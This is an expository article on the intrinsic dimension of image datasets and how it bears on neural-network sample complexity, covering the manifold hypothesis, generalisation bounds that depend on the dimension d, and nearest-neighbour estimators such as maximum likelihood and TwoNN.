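# The intrinsic dimension of image data and how well neural networks generalise

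## What intrinsic dimension is and why it might matter for learning

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent variables needed to describe how the data vary. A digital photograph is stored as thousands of numbers, but a collection of photographs may vary in far fewer ways. Some machine-learning researchers argue that this largely explains why neural networks can learn to recognise pictures from a modest number of examples.

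The COIL-20 image collection, made at Columbia University in 1996, contains greyscale images of 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles on a turntable. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels, so it is a list of 16,384 brightness values. For any one object, though, the angle of the turntable determines all of these values. They change gradually as the object turns and return to where they started after a full circle, so the images trace a closed loop in a space of 16,384 dimensions. A single number gives the position on the loop, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If the object also moved up and down in the frame, two numbers, angle and height, would determine the image. The images would then form a surface like the side of a tube, and the intrinsic dimension would be 2. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) builds test data on this principle. In one example, an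 ellipse on a 64 by 64 grid rotates and slides sideways, which gives two dimensions in a space of 4,096. Letting it also move vertically and change size gives four.

The ambient dimension, written D and sometimes called the extrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates stored for each image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so D = 150,528. The intrinsic dimension, written d, counts only the ways in which the images change. A parameter that doesn't affect the image adds nothing to d. For example, if only the rotation of a plain disc about its centre varies, every image is the same and d = 0.

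The intrinsic dimension d also doesn't depend on how much the set of images bends. If a single white pixel moves along a row of 64 positions on a black background, the 64 resulting images are mutually perpendicular vectors. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding flat low-dimensional structure, needs 63 dimensions to contain them all, but one number, the pixel's position, is enough to tell them apart. Image data often bend in this way, so researchers need methods that don't assume flatness to estimate d.

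A *manifold* is a possibly curved set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space near each of its points. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the deep learning textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), gives the example of the Earth's surface, which is round but which a walker can treat as a plane with two directions. The *manifold hypothesis* is the claim that real high-dimensional data, such as photographs, lie on or near a manifold whose dimension d is much smaller than D, the dimension of the space that contains the data.

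People use the word "manifold" loosely. The textbook allows the dimension to vary from place to place, as in a figure eight, which is a line everywhere except at the crossing. The value of d near one data point is therefore called the *local intrinsic dimension*. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, form a one-dimensional set that is not a manifold, because it branches. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. The objection is fair, but it weakens the argument about learning only slightly, because most of that argument depends on the low dimension. The argument can still hold if the set branches, or if images of different classes lie on separate pieces with different dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural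 Representations* (2026) cites evidence for such separate pieces.

### The curse of dimensionality

A network learns from a set of training examples, here images with labels. Its *training error* is its error on those examples, and its *test error* is its error on images it has not seen. *Generalisation* is how well the network does on unseen images, which researchers measure by the test error or by the gap between test and training error. Test error can be much higher than training error. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, for example, fit a degree-nine polynomial to a few points drawn from a quadratic curve. The polynomial passes through every point, so its training error is zero, but between the points it has a valley that the true curve lacks. Such mistakes become rarer with more training examples. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of examples, n, that a learner needs to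 reach a given test error.

The number of training examples n that a learner needs can grow exponentially with the dimension of the input space. Suppose a learner assumes only that nearby inputs have the same label. It can then predict the label of a new input only if it has seen an example close by. If we divide each axis of the input space into 10 intervals and require one example in each cell, we need 10 examples with one axis, 100 with two, 1,000 with three, and 10^d with d. This exponential growth is an instance of what Richard Bellman named the *curse of dimensionality*. Even a coarse grid with two intervals per axis requires 2^d examples.

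By this count, the choice of dimension in the exponent makes a large difference. For the rotating and sliding ellipse, a grid over the pixel values would have 10^4096 cells, while a grid over angle and position would have 10^2, or 100.

Real image classifiers are trained on far fewer than 10^4096 examples. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that networks learn complicated boundaries between classes from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, and that generative adversarial networks (GANs, which learn to produce new images from random inputs) can learn from a few thousand images in all. If sample complexity grows exponentially with dimension, the relevant dimension cannot be D. Pope and colleagues take this as a strong hint that image data have very low intrinsic dimension.

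This argument is reasonable as a hint but not conclusive, because a learner well matched to a simple rule can avoid the curse of dimensionality in a space of any dimension. The exponential count applies to a learner that assumes only that nearby images have similar labels. Suppose instead that the label records only whether a picture is brighter than some threshold, and that the learner considers only weighted sums of the pixel values. It has D weights to set, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to D rather than exponentially, even if d is not low.

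Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville make much the same point with a checkerboard. A learner that relies only on closeness needs an example in every square to predict the colours of the whole board, while one that assumes a repeating pattern needs only a few. They say deep learning makes a milder assumption of this kind, that the data arise from a composition of factors at several levels, and argue that this lets a network distinguish exponentially many regions using a limited number of examples. The same chapter therefore gives two explanations of how learning can avoid the curse of dimensionality, low intrinsic dimension and compositional structure. Both can be true, and a network that learns well from few images is evidence for either.

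Low intrinsic dimension makes the learning problem enormously smaller, but something more seems necessary. The lowest estimate that Pope and colleagues obtained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is d = 26. In 26 dimensions, a grid with 10 cells per axis has 10^26 cells, and even a cube has about 67 million corners. The usual version of ImageNet has roughly 1.3 million training images, which is too few for a learner that only compares neighbours.

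### Why images might have low dimension

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville set out the two observations behind the informal case for the manifold hypothesis. The first is that an image whose pixel values are chosen uniformly at random almost always looks like static, so natural images occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. The second is that each image has similar neighbours, which can be reached by small transformations such as dimming the lights, shifting or turning an object, or changing the colour of a surface.

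Neither observation alone shows that images have a low intrinsic dimension. A tiny volume does not imply a low dimension, since a ball with half the radius of another has only 1/2^D of its volume but the same dimension. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville recognise that concentration is not enough, and add the transformations for this reason. But the transformations only give a lower limit on the number of directions in which an image can change and remain an image. An upper limit needs the further premise that hardly any other such directions exist. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* supplies this premise with an example, saying that one can safely change the colour of the background, whereas random changes to the pixels just look like noise.

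For images of a single object, one can estimate d by counting the ways the scene can vary. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a widely used set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, for which the accepted value is d = 3, with two variables for the camera's position and one for the light. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) counts six variables, three for the object's rotation, two for a single light source and one for the distance to the camera. Ten objects that can each turn and move freely in space contribute sixty variables, even if none of them changes shape or texture. Sixty is still tiny beside 150,528, but counting in this way cannot establish whether everyday photographs have a d of 20, 200 or 2,000.

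The value of d also depends on the scale at which it is measured. A camera adds a little independent noise to every pixel, and at a fine enough scale that noise fills all D dimensions, which is why the hypothesis includes the words "on or near". Koulakis and Seibold had a milder version of this problem with their ellipse. When they made the steps of rotation and shift very fine but left the images at 64 by 64 pixels, neighbouring pictures differed mainly because of artefacts of drawing a smooth shape on a pixel grid.

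The manifold hypothesis remains in dispute. Pope and colleagues call it "controversial" before siding with it, and Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who think it is at least approximately right for images, sounds and text, grant that it may not always be correct or useful. According to *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, many researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s tried to identify the manifolds of images of objects under changing pose and light, with limited success. For text, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applies statistical tests to the lists of numbers that language models use to represent pieces of text, and rejects the assumption that they form a smooth and regular set. The tests cannot identify the kind of irregularity, and text fragments are discrete in a way that photographs are not, so the result is a reason for caution about images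 but does not show that the hypothesis fails for them.

### Three quantities with one name

The phrase "intrinsic dimension" has three meanings in the deep-learning literature, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. The sense used so far here is the dimension of the data, which is the number of variables needed to describe the variation in the images, regardless of the network trained on them.

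Each layer of a network also turns an image into a list of activations. Across a dataset, a layer's lists form a cloud of points with its own intrinsic dimension, the *representation dimension*, which changes from layer to layer and during training. Ansuini and colleagues (2019), cited by Pope and colleagues, found that it falls in the late layers. A low value there could mean that the data are simple, but it could equally mean that the network has discarded everything irrelevant to the label.

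The remaining sense of intrinsic dimension concerns the network's parameters and is not directly connected to the geometry of images. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many directions a network's parameters need to move in to learn a task. Their toy case has 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move without spoiling a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10.

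This calculation can't be done by hand for a real network with P parameters, so Li and colleagues measure the intrinsic dimension instead. They give all the parameters random starting values θ₀ and freeze them. They then draw a random matrix A with P rows and m columns, freeze it too, and train only a list z of m numbers, so the parameters are always θ = θ₀ + Az. This confines the network to a random m-dimensional slice of its parameter space. They raise m until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way, and take that value of m as the intrinsic dimension.

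On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, while a convolutional network with 44,426 parameters had one of about 290. The images were the same, so this quantity depends on the network as well as the task. It is also much larger than the intrinsic dimension of the digit images themselves, which Pope and colleagues estimated at between 7 and 13. It is fairly stable within one family of networks, varying by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24.

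### What Pope and colleagues claimed

Phillip Pope, Chen Zhu, Ahmed Abdelkader, Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein, most of them at the University of Maryland, asked how low the intrinsic dimension of popular image datasets is and whether it affects how well networks learn from them. They first presented *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* at a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, and published the full paper at another, ICLR, in 2021.

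The paper makes three claims. First, estimates of the intrinsic dimension d from the distances between images are reliable enough to use, because they come out about right on GAN images whose dimension the experimenter can cap in advance. Second, common datasets have a d that is orders of magnitude below D, the number of values stored per image. For ImageNet, the estimates of d range from 26 to 43, while D is 150,528. Third, classifiers need more training examples to reach a given test error when d is higher, but raising D with d fixed makes little or no difference.

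From this, Pope and colleagues conclude that deep networks exploit the low dimension of natural images. This is a stronger claim than any of the three, because it concerns the cause of the networks' success. Their closing discussion is more careful and treats intrinsic dimension as one important factor among others, such as the number of classes and how well separated they are. They had reason to expect their findings, because the bounds they cite from learning theory grow exponentially with d and do not contain D.

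## Theorems that tie sample size to intrinsic dimension

Some bounds depend on the intrinsic dimension d rather than the ambient dimension D because, when data lie on a low-dimensional set, a moderate number of training examples is enough for most new points to be close to one of them. The simplest such bound takes only a few lines to derive.

### From distance to test loss

Suppose we draw n training images and a test image x uniformly at random from a manifold of dimension d and volume V. A ball of radius r around x contains a patch of the manifold whose volume is proportional to r^d, so the patch contains about n × r^d / V training images. This count reaches one when r is about (V/n)^(1/d). The distance from a test image to its nearest training image therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/d).

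COIL-20 has 72 photographs of each object, taken 5 degrees apart on a turntable, so d = 1 for one object and halving the spacing would take twice as many photographs. If the object also moved up and down, halving the spacing in both variables would take four times as many, and with d variables it takes 2^d times as many. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect how fast the patch grows with r.

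To bound error using distance, we need labels and network outputs to change gradually as the input changes. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound for networks that fit every training example exactly, assuming finite Lipschitz constants for the true labelling function (K_F), the trained network (K_f) and the loss function (K_L).

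Suppose a test image x is at distance r from its nearest training image, where the network's output equals the true label. Between the two images, the label changes by at most K_F × r and the output by at most K_f × r, so at x the label and output differ by at most (K_F + K_f) × r. The loss at x is at most K_L times that difference. Since r is of order n^(-1/d), the test loss is at most of order K_L × max(K_F, K_f) × n^(-1/d).

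Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, restate the theorem for classifiers with labels 0 and 1, which makes the condition on the labels strict. If two images at distance r have different labels, K_F is at least 1/r, so K_F is finite only if there is a gap between the classes. They estimate K_F from pairs of images and call the estimate label sharpness. A function can match every training label and still vary steeply between the training points, as the degree-nine polynomial did, and K_f is then so large that the bound is of little use. Konz and Mazurowski give a proof that K_f converges to K_F as n grows, which would make the bound independent of the network.

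Earlier theorems assume a condition on the shape of the boundary between classes instead of a gap between them. According to Pope and colleagues, Narayanan and Niyogi (2009) proved that the number of examples needed to learn a well-conditioned boundary between two classes grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold that contains them. Roughly, a boundary is well-conditioned if it doesn't bend sharply or pass close to itself. Narayanan and Mitter (2010) proved a similar result for finding a manifold that fits the data, and neither bound contains D.

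### What the bound gives for photographs

If the bound on the test loss shrinks as n^(-1/d), halving it takes 2^d times as many training examples. At the lowest estimate for ImageNet, d = 26, that means about 67 million times as many images, or about 87 trillion in total. At the highest estimate, d = 43, it means about 9 trillion times as many. Collecting ten times as many images would lower the bound by 8% at d = 26 and by 5% at d = 43.

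Trained networks can improve faster than the bound. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained networks on 100 to 500 MNIST digits and found that the test error fell roughly as n^(-0.20). With d between 7 and 13, the range Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST, the bound falls only as n^(-0.14) to n^(-0.08). The exponent of 0.20 is rough because the range of n is narrow.

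Learning faster than an upper bound doesn't contradict the bound, but the bound then explains little about the learning. This argument therefore can't account for the observed learning by low d alone. The argument is weak because it compares each test image with a single neighbour and assumes only that labels don't change too fast.

### What smoothness adds

Bahri and colleagues expect typical networks to beat their own bound when the functions involved are smooth. The loss is zero at a training point and can't go below zero, so near that point it rises with the square of the distance rather than in proportion to it. This gives a test loss of order n^(-2/d). If the network also approximates the true function well by flat pieces, the gap between them grows as the square of the distance, and the squared error as its fourth power, which gives n^(-4/d). At d = 26, ten times the data then lowers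 the loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the data. This is an argument about typical cases and not a theorem. (The same reasoning for network size gives a loss that falls as P^(-4/d).)

Statisticians have a precise result for regression, the task of predicting a number. Suppose each training value is f₀(x) plus random noise, where the target function f₀ has s bounded derivatives along the manifold. One can estimate f₀ by dividing the manifold into cells of width h and fitting a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell. The polynomial misses f₀ by about h^s, which contributes h^(2s) to the squared error. Each cell holds about n × h^d training points, and averaging over them reduces the squared error from noise to about 1/(n × h^d).

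Smaller cells make the polynomials more accurate but leave fewer points to average out the noise. The two resulting errors are equal when h = n^(-1/(2s+d)), and the mean squared error is then of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)). Halving the typical error, which is the square root of this quantity, takes 2^(2+d/s) times as much data. This factor depends on dimension and smoothness only through the ratio d/s, so doubling the number of derivatives helps as much as halving the dimension.

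| Guarantee | Data needed to halve it, d = 26 | Data needed to halve it, d = 43 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(-1/d) bound on the loss | 67 million times | 9 trillion times |
| Typical error, s = 1 | 268 million times | 35 trillion times |
| Typical error, s = 2 | 33,000 times | 12 million times |
| Typical error, s = 4 | 360 times | 6,900 times |
| Typical error, s = 10 | 24 times | 79 times |

With one derivative, the requirement is four times that of the nearest-neighbour bound because the learner must average out noise. With ten derivatives, the requirement becomes practical, but only because d is low. If we replaced d with D = 150,528, halving the error at s = 10 would mean multiplying the sample size by a number with more than 4,500 digits.

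Low dimension and smoothness together could therefore explain learning from photographs. But s describes an unknown function and is much harder to estimate from a dataset than d. Someone who chooses s after seeing a learning curve can match almost any rate of improvement.

### Deep networks that reach the smooth rate

Fitting polynomials in cells requires knowing where the manifold is, but a neural network receives only pixel values. In 2019, three papers proved that deep networks can still reach the rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. All three concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise.

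Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that the manifold is smooth and bounded, that f₀ has s bounded derivatives, and that the noise is independent of the images and rarely large. They also assume that the manifold has a positive *reach*, the distance within which every point off the manifold has a single closest point on it. The reach of a sphere is its radius. A small reach means the manifold bends sharply or two parts of it nearly touch.

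Their proof constructs a network that approximates f₀. They cover the manifold with balls of radius less than half the reach, so that the patch inside each ball is nearly flat. One part of the network computes the distance from the input to the centre of each ball to identify the patches that contain the input. Another part projects the input onto the d-dimensional space tangent to each patch and evaluates a polynomial approximation of f₀ there. ReLUs can't multiply two numbers exactly, but they can approximate squares very closely, and the identity ab = ((a+b)² − (a−b)²)/4 turns squares into products. The network then combines the polynomials from the patches that contain the input.

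To bring the error of this approximation down to ε, the network needs about ε^(-d/s) parameters, plus a number that grows slightly faster than D. If the data did not lie on the manifold, it would need about ε^(-D/s). The theorem about learning shows that if a network of this size fits the training data as well as any network of its kind can, its mean squared error is at most of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)) × (log n)³.

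Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, obtains the same rate by treating the target as a composition. Early layers turn the D pixel values into d local coordinates, and later layers compute a function of those d numbers. The result requires the maps between pixels and coordinates to be smooth in both directions, and it holds with weights no larger than 1. It connects the two explanations given by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, because a low-dimensional manifold becomes one instance of compositional structure.

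Nakada and Imaizumi use the *Minkowski dimension*, which is d if the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover a set grows as ε^(-d) as ε shrinks. The set doesn't have to be a manifold. It can have corners or branches, or even be a fractal such as the Koch curve, a jagged line in the plane with d ≈ 1.26. The objection that image data may branch, and so not form a manifold, therefore has little force against this result.

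Nakada and Imaizumi also prove a lower bound. For any learning method, there is a target function with smoothness s and a data distribution of dimension at most d for which the mean squared error is at least of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)). Any method that guarantees a given error on all such problems therefore needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

In these theorems D disappears from the exponent of n, but it can remain in the constants. Nakada and Imaizumi's limit on the number of parameters includes a factor D^d, which for ImageNet at d = 26 is about 10^134. Chen and colleagues' error bound depends on D only through its logarithm, but the number of patches in their construction grows as the reach shrinks, and halving the reach can multiply that number by 2^d. Smoothness reduces the extra data needed to halve the error, but covering the manifold brings back some of the exponential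 dependence on d.

Some older methods also adapt to d. Chen and colleagues list several, including k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average label of the k closest examples, and kernel regression, which gives closer examples more weight. So adaptation to d can't by itself explain why networks classify photographs better than nearest-neighbour methods do. The known guarantees for these older methods cover targets with at most one or two derivatives, whereas those for networks cover any s, and Nakada and Imaizumi's also cover rougher sets of data. In Nakada and Imaizumi's simulations with D = 5 and up to 300 examples, on a set that is not a smooth manifold, networks had lower error than both older methods.

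### When low dimension is not enough

The ReLU theorems cover how many examples are needed by the network that fits the training data best within a given class, but not the computation needed to find that network. Schmidt-Hieber calls finding it extremely hard, if not infeasible. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) study when an algorithm can learn in time polynomial in D. Their target function is itself a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so a network that gives the right answers exists. They prove that low dimension and limited curvature do not guarantee efficient learning, even at d = 1.

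Their counterexample is a long, smooth curve inside a D-dimensional cube whose corners correspond to strings of zeros and ones. The curve passes near exponentially many corners in the order of a Gray code, in which each string differs from the next in one digit. One number gives the position on the curve, but to a learner the points look almost like random strings. The target function computes a parity, which records whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd or even number of ones.

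Parities are hard to learn for algorithms that, like gradient descent, use only averages over the data. Kiani and colleagues prove that, on manifolds whose reach grows more slowly than the square root of D, any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of D. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, they extend the hardness result to algorithms that don't rely only on averages.

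This is consistent with the bound of order n^(-1/d). The distance to the nearest training point is about (V/n)^(1/d), where V is the curve's length, so for fixed d it shrinks at that rate as n grows. But the number of examples needed to bring the distance below a given value is proportional to V, which is exponential in D.

Efficient learning therefore becomes possible again if the manifold's volume is also limited. Kiani and colleagues call a manifold efficiently sampleable if a number of examples polynomial in D and 1/ε is enough to put a training point within ε of almost every point on it. ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and limited weights have a Lipschitz constant that grows only polynomially with D, so on such a manifold, copying the network's output at the nearest training point gives a small error. Manifolds with positive Ricci curvature, which curve like a sphere everywhere,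 meet the condition because their size is limited. So do manifolds of fixed dimension whose reach grows faster than the square root of D.

Kiani and colleagues' experiments agreed with both the guarantee and the hardness result. With inputs from a 10-dimensional sphere, networks trained on 1,000 examples reached low test error at every D they tried. With inputs from the one-dimensional curve, training failed once D was large, even though the network received fresh examples at every step. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real images fall between these cases, because their intrinsic dimension varies from class to class. Neither result covers that situation.

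### Generative models

Diffusion models generate images, which is harder than classifying them because the model must learn the whole distribution of the data. During training, noise gradually replaces each image, and a network learns to reverse the process by estimating the *score*, the direction in which the probability density of the noisy images rises fastest.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, prove that this task also depends mainly on d. They assume a smooth, bounded manifold with positive reach and a probability density on it that has smoothness s and is nowhere close to zero. The squared error of the estimated score then falls as n^(-2s/(2s+d)), the same rate as in regression. The Wasserstein distance between the generated and true distributions, which is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one into the other,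 falls as n^(-(s+1)/(2s+d)). For s = 1 and d = 26, halving this distance takes about 16,000 times as much data. The Wasserstein rate matches a known lower bound for data that fill a d-dimensional cube, so no method can improve on it across all such distributions.

The theorem holds only when n exceeds τ^(-(2s+d)), where τ is the reach, so greater curvature can raise the number of images required. With a reach of 0.5, s = 1 and d = 26, n must exceed 268 million. The bound on the distance also includes a power of D of at least d/2 + 1, and at d = 26 this factor exceeds 10^72 for ImageNet-sized images. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier result had constants exponential in D, so a polynomial factor is progress, but the guarantee is still vacuous for any existing dataset. The theorem does establish how the error scales once n is enormous.

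### From sufficient conditions to real networks

An upper bound gives sufficient conditions for learning, so learning may also succeed when they do not hold. Schmidt-Hieber gives an example in which the data fill all D dimensions but the target function ignores many of them. In a photograph, these might be background details that vary freely and do not affect the label. His construction still needs only about as many parameters as the d relevant dimensions require, so a high measured dimension does not imply that a task is hard.

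A task with a low measured dimension can still be hard. Nakada and Imaizumi's lower bound concerns the hardest problem at each d, but every d also has trivial problems. For example, parity on a one-dimensional curve can be much harder to learn than a single label shared by all images in a thousand-dimensional dataset. The theorems justify ranking datasets by d only when smoothness, reach, volume and the separation of classes are similar, and these may not be similar for MNIST and ImageNet.

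The theorems also don't show that networks trained in practice behave like the ones they cover. The results of Chen and colleagues, Schmidt-Hieber, and Nakada and Imaizumi apply to the best-fitting network in a class whose size depends on d and s, which practitioners don't know. Bahri and colleagues' bound applies to any network that fits the training data, however it was found, but only if its Lipschitz constant stays bounded.

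In a simulation, Nakada and Imaizumi used a standard optimiser to train four-layer networks on up to 1,000 points from spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 and 100, all in a space with D = 128. The error was lower for smaller d, and it fell faster with n at d = 4 and 16 than at 64 and 100. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the spheres and smooth target were chosen to meet the theory's assumptions, which photographs may not meet.

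## How dimension is estimated from distances between neighbours

The theorems take the intrinsic dimension d as given, but nobody knows d for a collection of photographs, so researchers estimate it from the images. Most use the distances between neighbouring images. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

These estimators rely on the same fact as the n^(-1/d) bound, that the number of data points within a radius r of a given point grows as r^d. If a ball around an image contains 10 other images, and a ball with a 10% larger radius contains 26, then 1.1^d = 2.6 and d is about 10. The density of the data cancels out of this ratio, so we don't need to know it.

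The calculation is valid if the manifold is nearly flat and the density nearly constant inside the larger ball. The manifold can still bend a lot over longer distances.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), use the exact distances to several neighbours instead of counts at two radii. Let T_j be the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. As a ball around x grows, it takes in more neighbours, and Levina and Bickel model their arrivals as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given rate. The expected number of images within distance t of x is c × t^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension and c depends on the number of images n and the local density. The rate of new arrivals is the derivative of this, c × d × t^(d−1).

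Suppose the ball has grown to radius R and has met N neighbours. The likelihood of the observed distances is the product of the rates at T_1, ..., T_N, multiplied by exp(−c × R^d), which accounts for the absence of neighbours at other distances. Its logarithm is

N log c + N log d + (d − 1) Σ log T_j − c × R^d.

We choose c and d to maximise this. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c × R^d = N. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives N/d + Σ log T_j − c × R^d × log R = 0. Substituting the first result into the second gives N/d = Σ log(R/T_j), so 1/d is the average of log(R/T_j).

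In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours k and take T_k as the radius. The estimate at x is then

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

For example, suppose k = 4 and the distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The natural logarithms of 1.3/1.0, 1.3/1.1 and 1.3/1.2 are 0.262, 0.167 and 0.080. Their average is 0.170, and its inverse, about 5.9, is the estimated dimension. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every distance would not change the estimate.

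Neighbours at nearly equal distances from a point suggest a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Distances of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give an estimate of about 51, while distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give about 1.3.

### Averaging over the dataset

An estimate from one image and a few neighbours is very noisy, so we need to combine the estimates from many images. Levina and Bickel took their ordinary average, which is too high when k is small. If the assumptions hold, the average of log(T_k/T_j) equals 1/d in expectation, but its inverse is too large on average because a few images whose neighbours happen to lie at almost the same distance produce very large estimates. Levina and Bickel calculated that the expected estimate is d × (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is twice the true value at k = 3 and 6% too high at k = 20. They noted that dividing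 by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes this bias.

David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a different remedy in a 2005 comment, which was to average the inverses of the local estimates and then invert the result. Local estimates of 4 and 12 have an ordinary average of 8. Their inverses are 0.25 and 0.083, which average 0.167, so the corrected value is 6. As Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, explain, this follows from applying the likelihood consistently. If all images share one d and we treat their neighbourhoods as independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is greatest at the inverse of the average inverse. Pope and colleagues use this version:

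d̂ = [ (1/(n(k − 1))) × Σ_i Σ_j log(T_k(x_i)/T_j(x_i)) ]^(−1).

The correction treats differences between local estimates as noise. If half of a dataset had dimension 4 and the other half 12, the formula would return about 6, which describes neither half and is below the average of 8.

Dividing by k − 2 and averaging the inverses correct the same bias, so using both makes the estimate too low, multiplying it by (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is one half at k = 3. Judging from their published estimates, Pope and colleagues seem to have used both. For GAN images with two free input variables, their estimates are 1.1, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2 at k = 3, 5, 10 and 20. Undoing the extra correction gives 2.2, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.3, which hardly depend on k. It changes their ImageNet estimates at the same values of k from 26, 38, 43 and 43 to 52, 51, 48 and 45.

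The formula in their paper divides by k − 1, so their software most likely divided by k − 2. The only evidence is the pattern in the numbers, which fits closely. If this explanation is right, the formula gives a dimension of 45 to 52 for ImageNet, not 26 to 43. That is still tiny compared with the 150,528 pixel values in each image, and the datasets keep the same ranking at any one k, because the factor is the same for all of them. But the theorems put d in an exponent, where the difference has a large effect.

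### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It needs the manifold to be flat and the density constant only out to T_2, the distance to the second neighbour.

Given T_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius T_2. The ratio T_2/T_1 exceeds a number μ exactly when the nearest neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius T_2/μ, which has a fraction μ^(−d) of the volume. The probability that the ratio exceeds μ is therefore μ^(−d), whatever the density. The second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points when d = 2, but for only 8% when d = 26.

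To estimate d, Facco and colleagues compute the ratio for every point and find what fraction of the ratios exceeds each value μ. They plot minus the logarithm of this fraction against log μ. The points should lie near a straight line through the origin with slope d.

A few very large ratios can spoil the fit, so the highest 10% are discarded. With 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution that has many outliers, discarding them changed the estimate from 6 to 22. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, the estimate changed only from 14.1 to 13.9.

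With k = 2, the maximum-likelihood formula uses the same ratios as TwoNN, and its estimate is the inverse of the average of log(T_2/T_1). TwoNN differs only in fitting a line and discarding some of the ratios. Both methods depend heavily on the shortest distances in the dataset, which camera noise and near-duplicate images affect most.

### How many neighbours to use

A small k makes the estimate for a single image noisy. At k = 10, Levina and Bickel's variance formula gives a standard error of about 38% of d. But the noise largely averages out over a dataset. If we treat the neighbourhoods as independent, the relative standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1/√(n(k − 1)), which is 0.7% for 10,000 images at k = 3. This is why Pope and colleagues prefer small values of k, though they report results for several values without choosing one.

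A large k makes the ball around each image bigger, so the manifold may bend inside it and the density may change. The estimate can then be too high or too low, and Granata and Carnevale (2016) describe a cause of each in *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances*. If the manifold folds back on itself, like a rolled-up sheet, a large ball also picks up points from the next layer, so the number of points in the ball grows faster than r^d and the estimate is too high. If the ball extends past the edge of the data, the number grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate is too low.

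Edges matter more in high dimensions because more of the data lies near them. In a square, 19% of the area is within 5% of the side length from an edge. In a 26-dimensional cube, 94% of the volume is that close to a face.

Levina and Bickel saw the downward error in simulations with normally distributed points. Their uncorrected average was too high for the first few values of k. After that, the estimate was fairly stable but drifted below the true value as k grew, especially for high d and small n. They chose to average the estimates for k = 10 to 20. Pope and colleagues instead describe an upward bias that grows with k, but a mistaken division by k − 2 would make their estimates rise with k in this way.

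In high dimensions, changing k has little effect on the size of the neighbourhood, because its radius T_k grows only as k^(1/d). Going from k = 3 to k = 20 multiplies the radius by 2.6 when d = 2, but by only 1.08 when d = 26. Agreement between estimates made with different values of k is therefore weak evidence that the manifold is flat or the density constant over longer distances.

### Other estimators

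The *correlation dimension* is calculated from the fraction of all pairs of points in the dataset that lie within distance r of each other. At small r, this fraction grows as r^d, so d is the slope of its logarithm against log r. The method needs enough close pairs to show this slope. Granata and Carnevale cite a rule that this takes about 10^(d/2) points, which is 10^5 for d = 10 and 10^10 for d = 20.

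The user must also choose the range of r over which to measure the slope. On 481 video frames of a rotating hand, Levina and Bickel found two straight stretches in the plot, which gave dimensions of 19.7 and 3.9.

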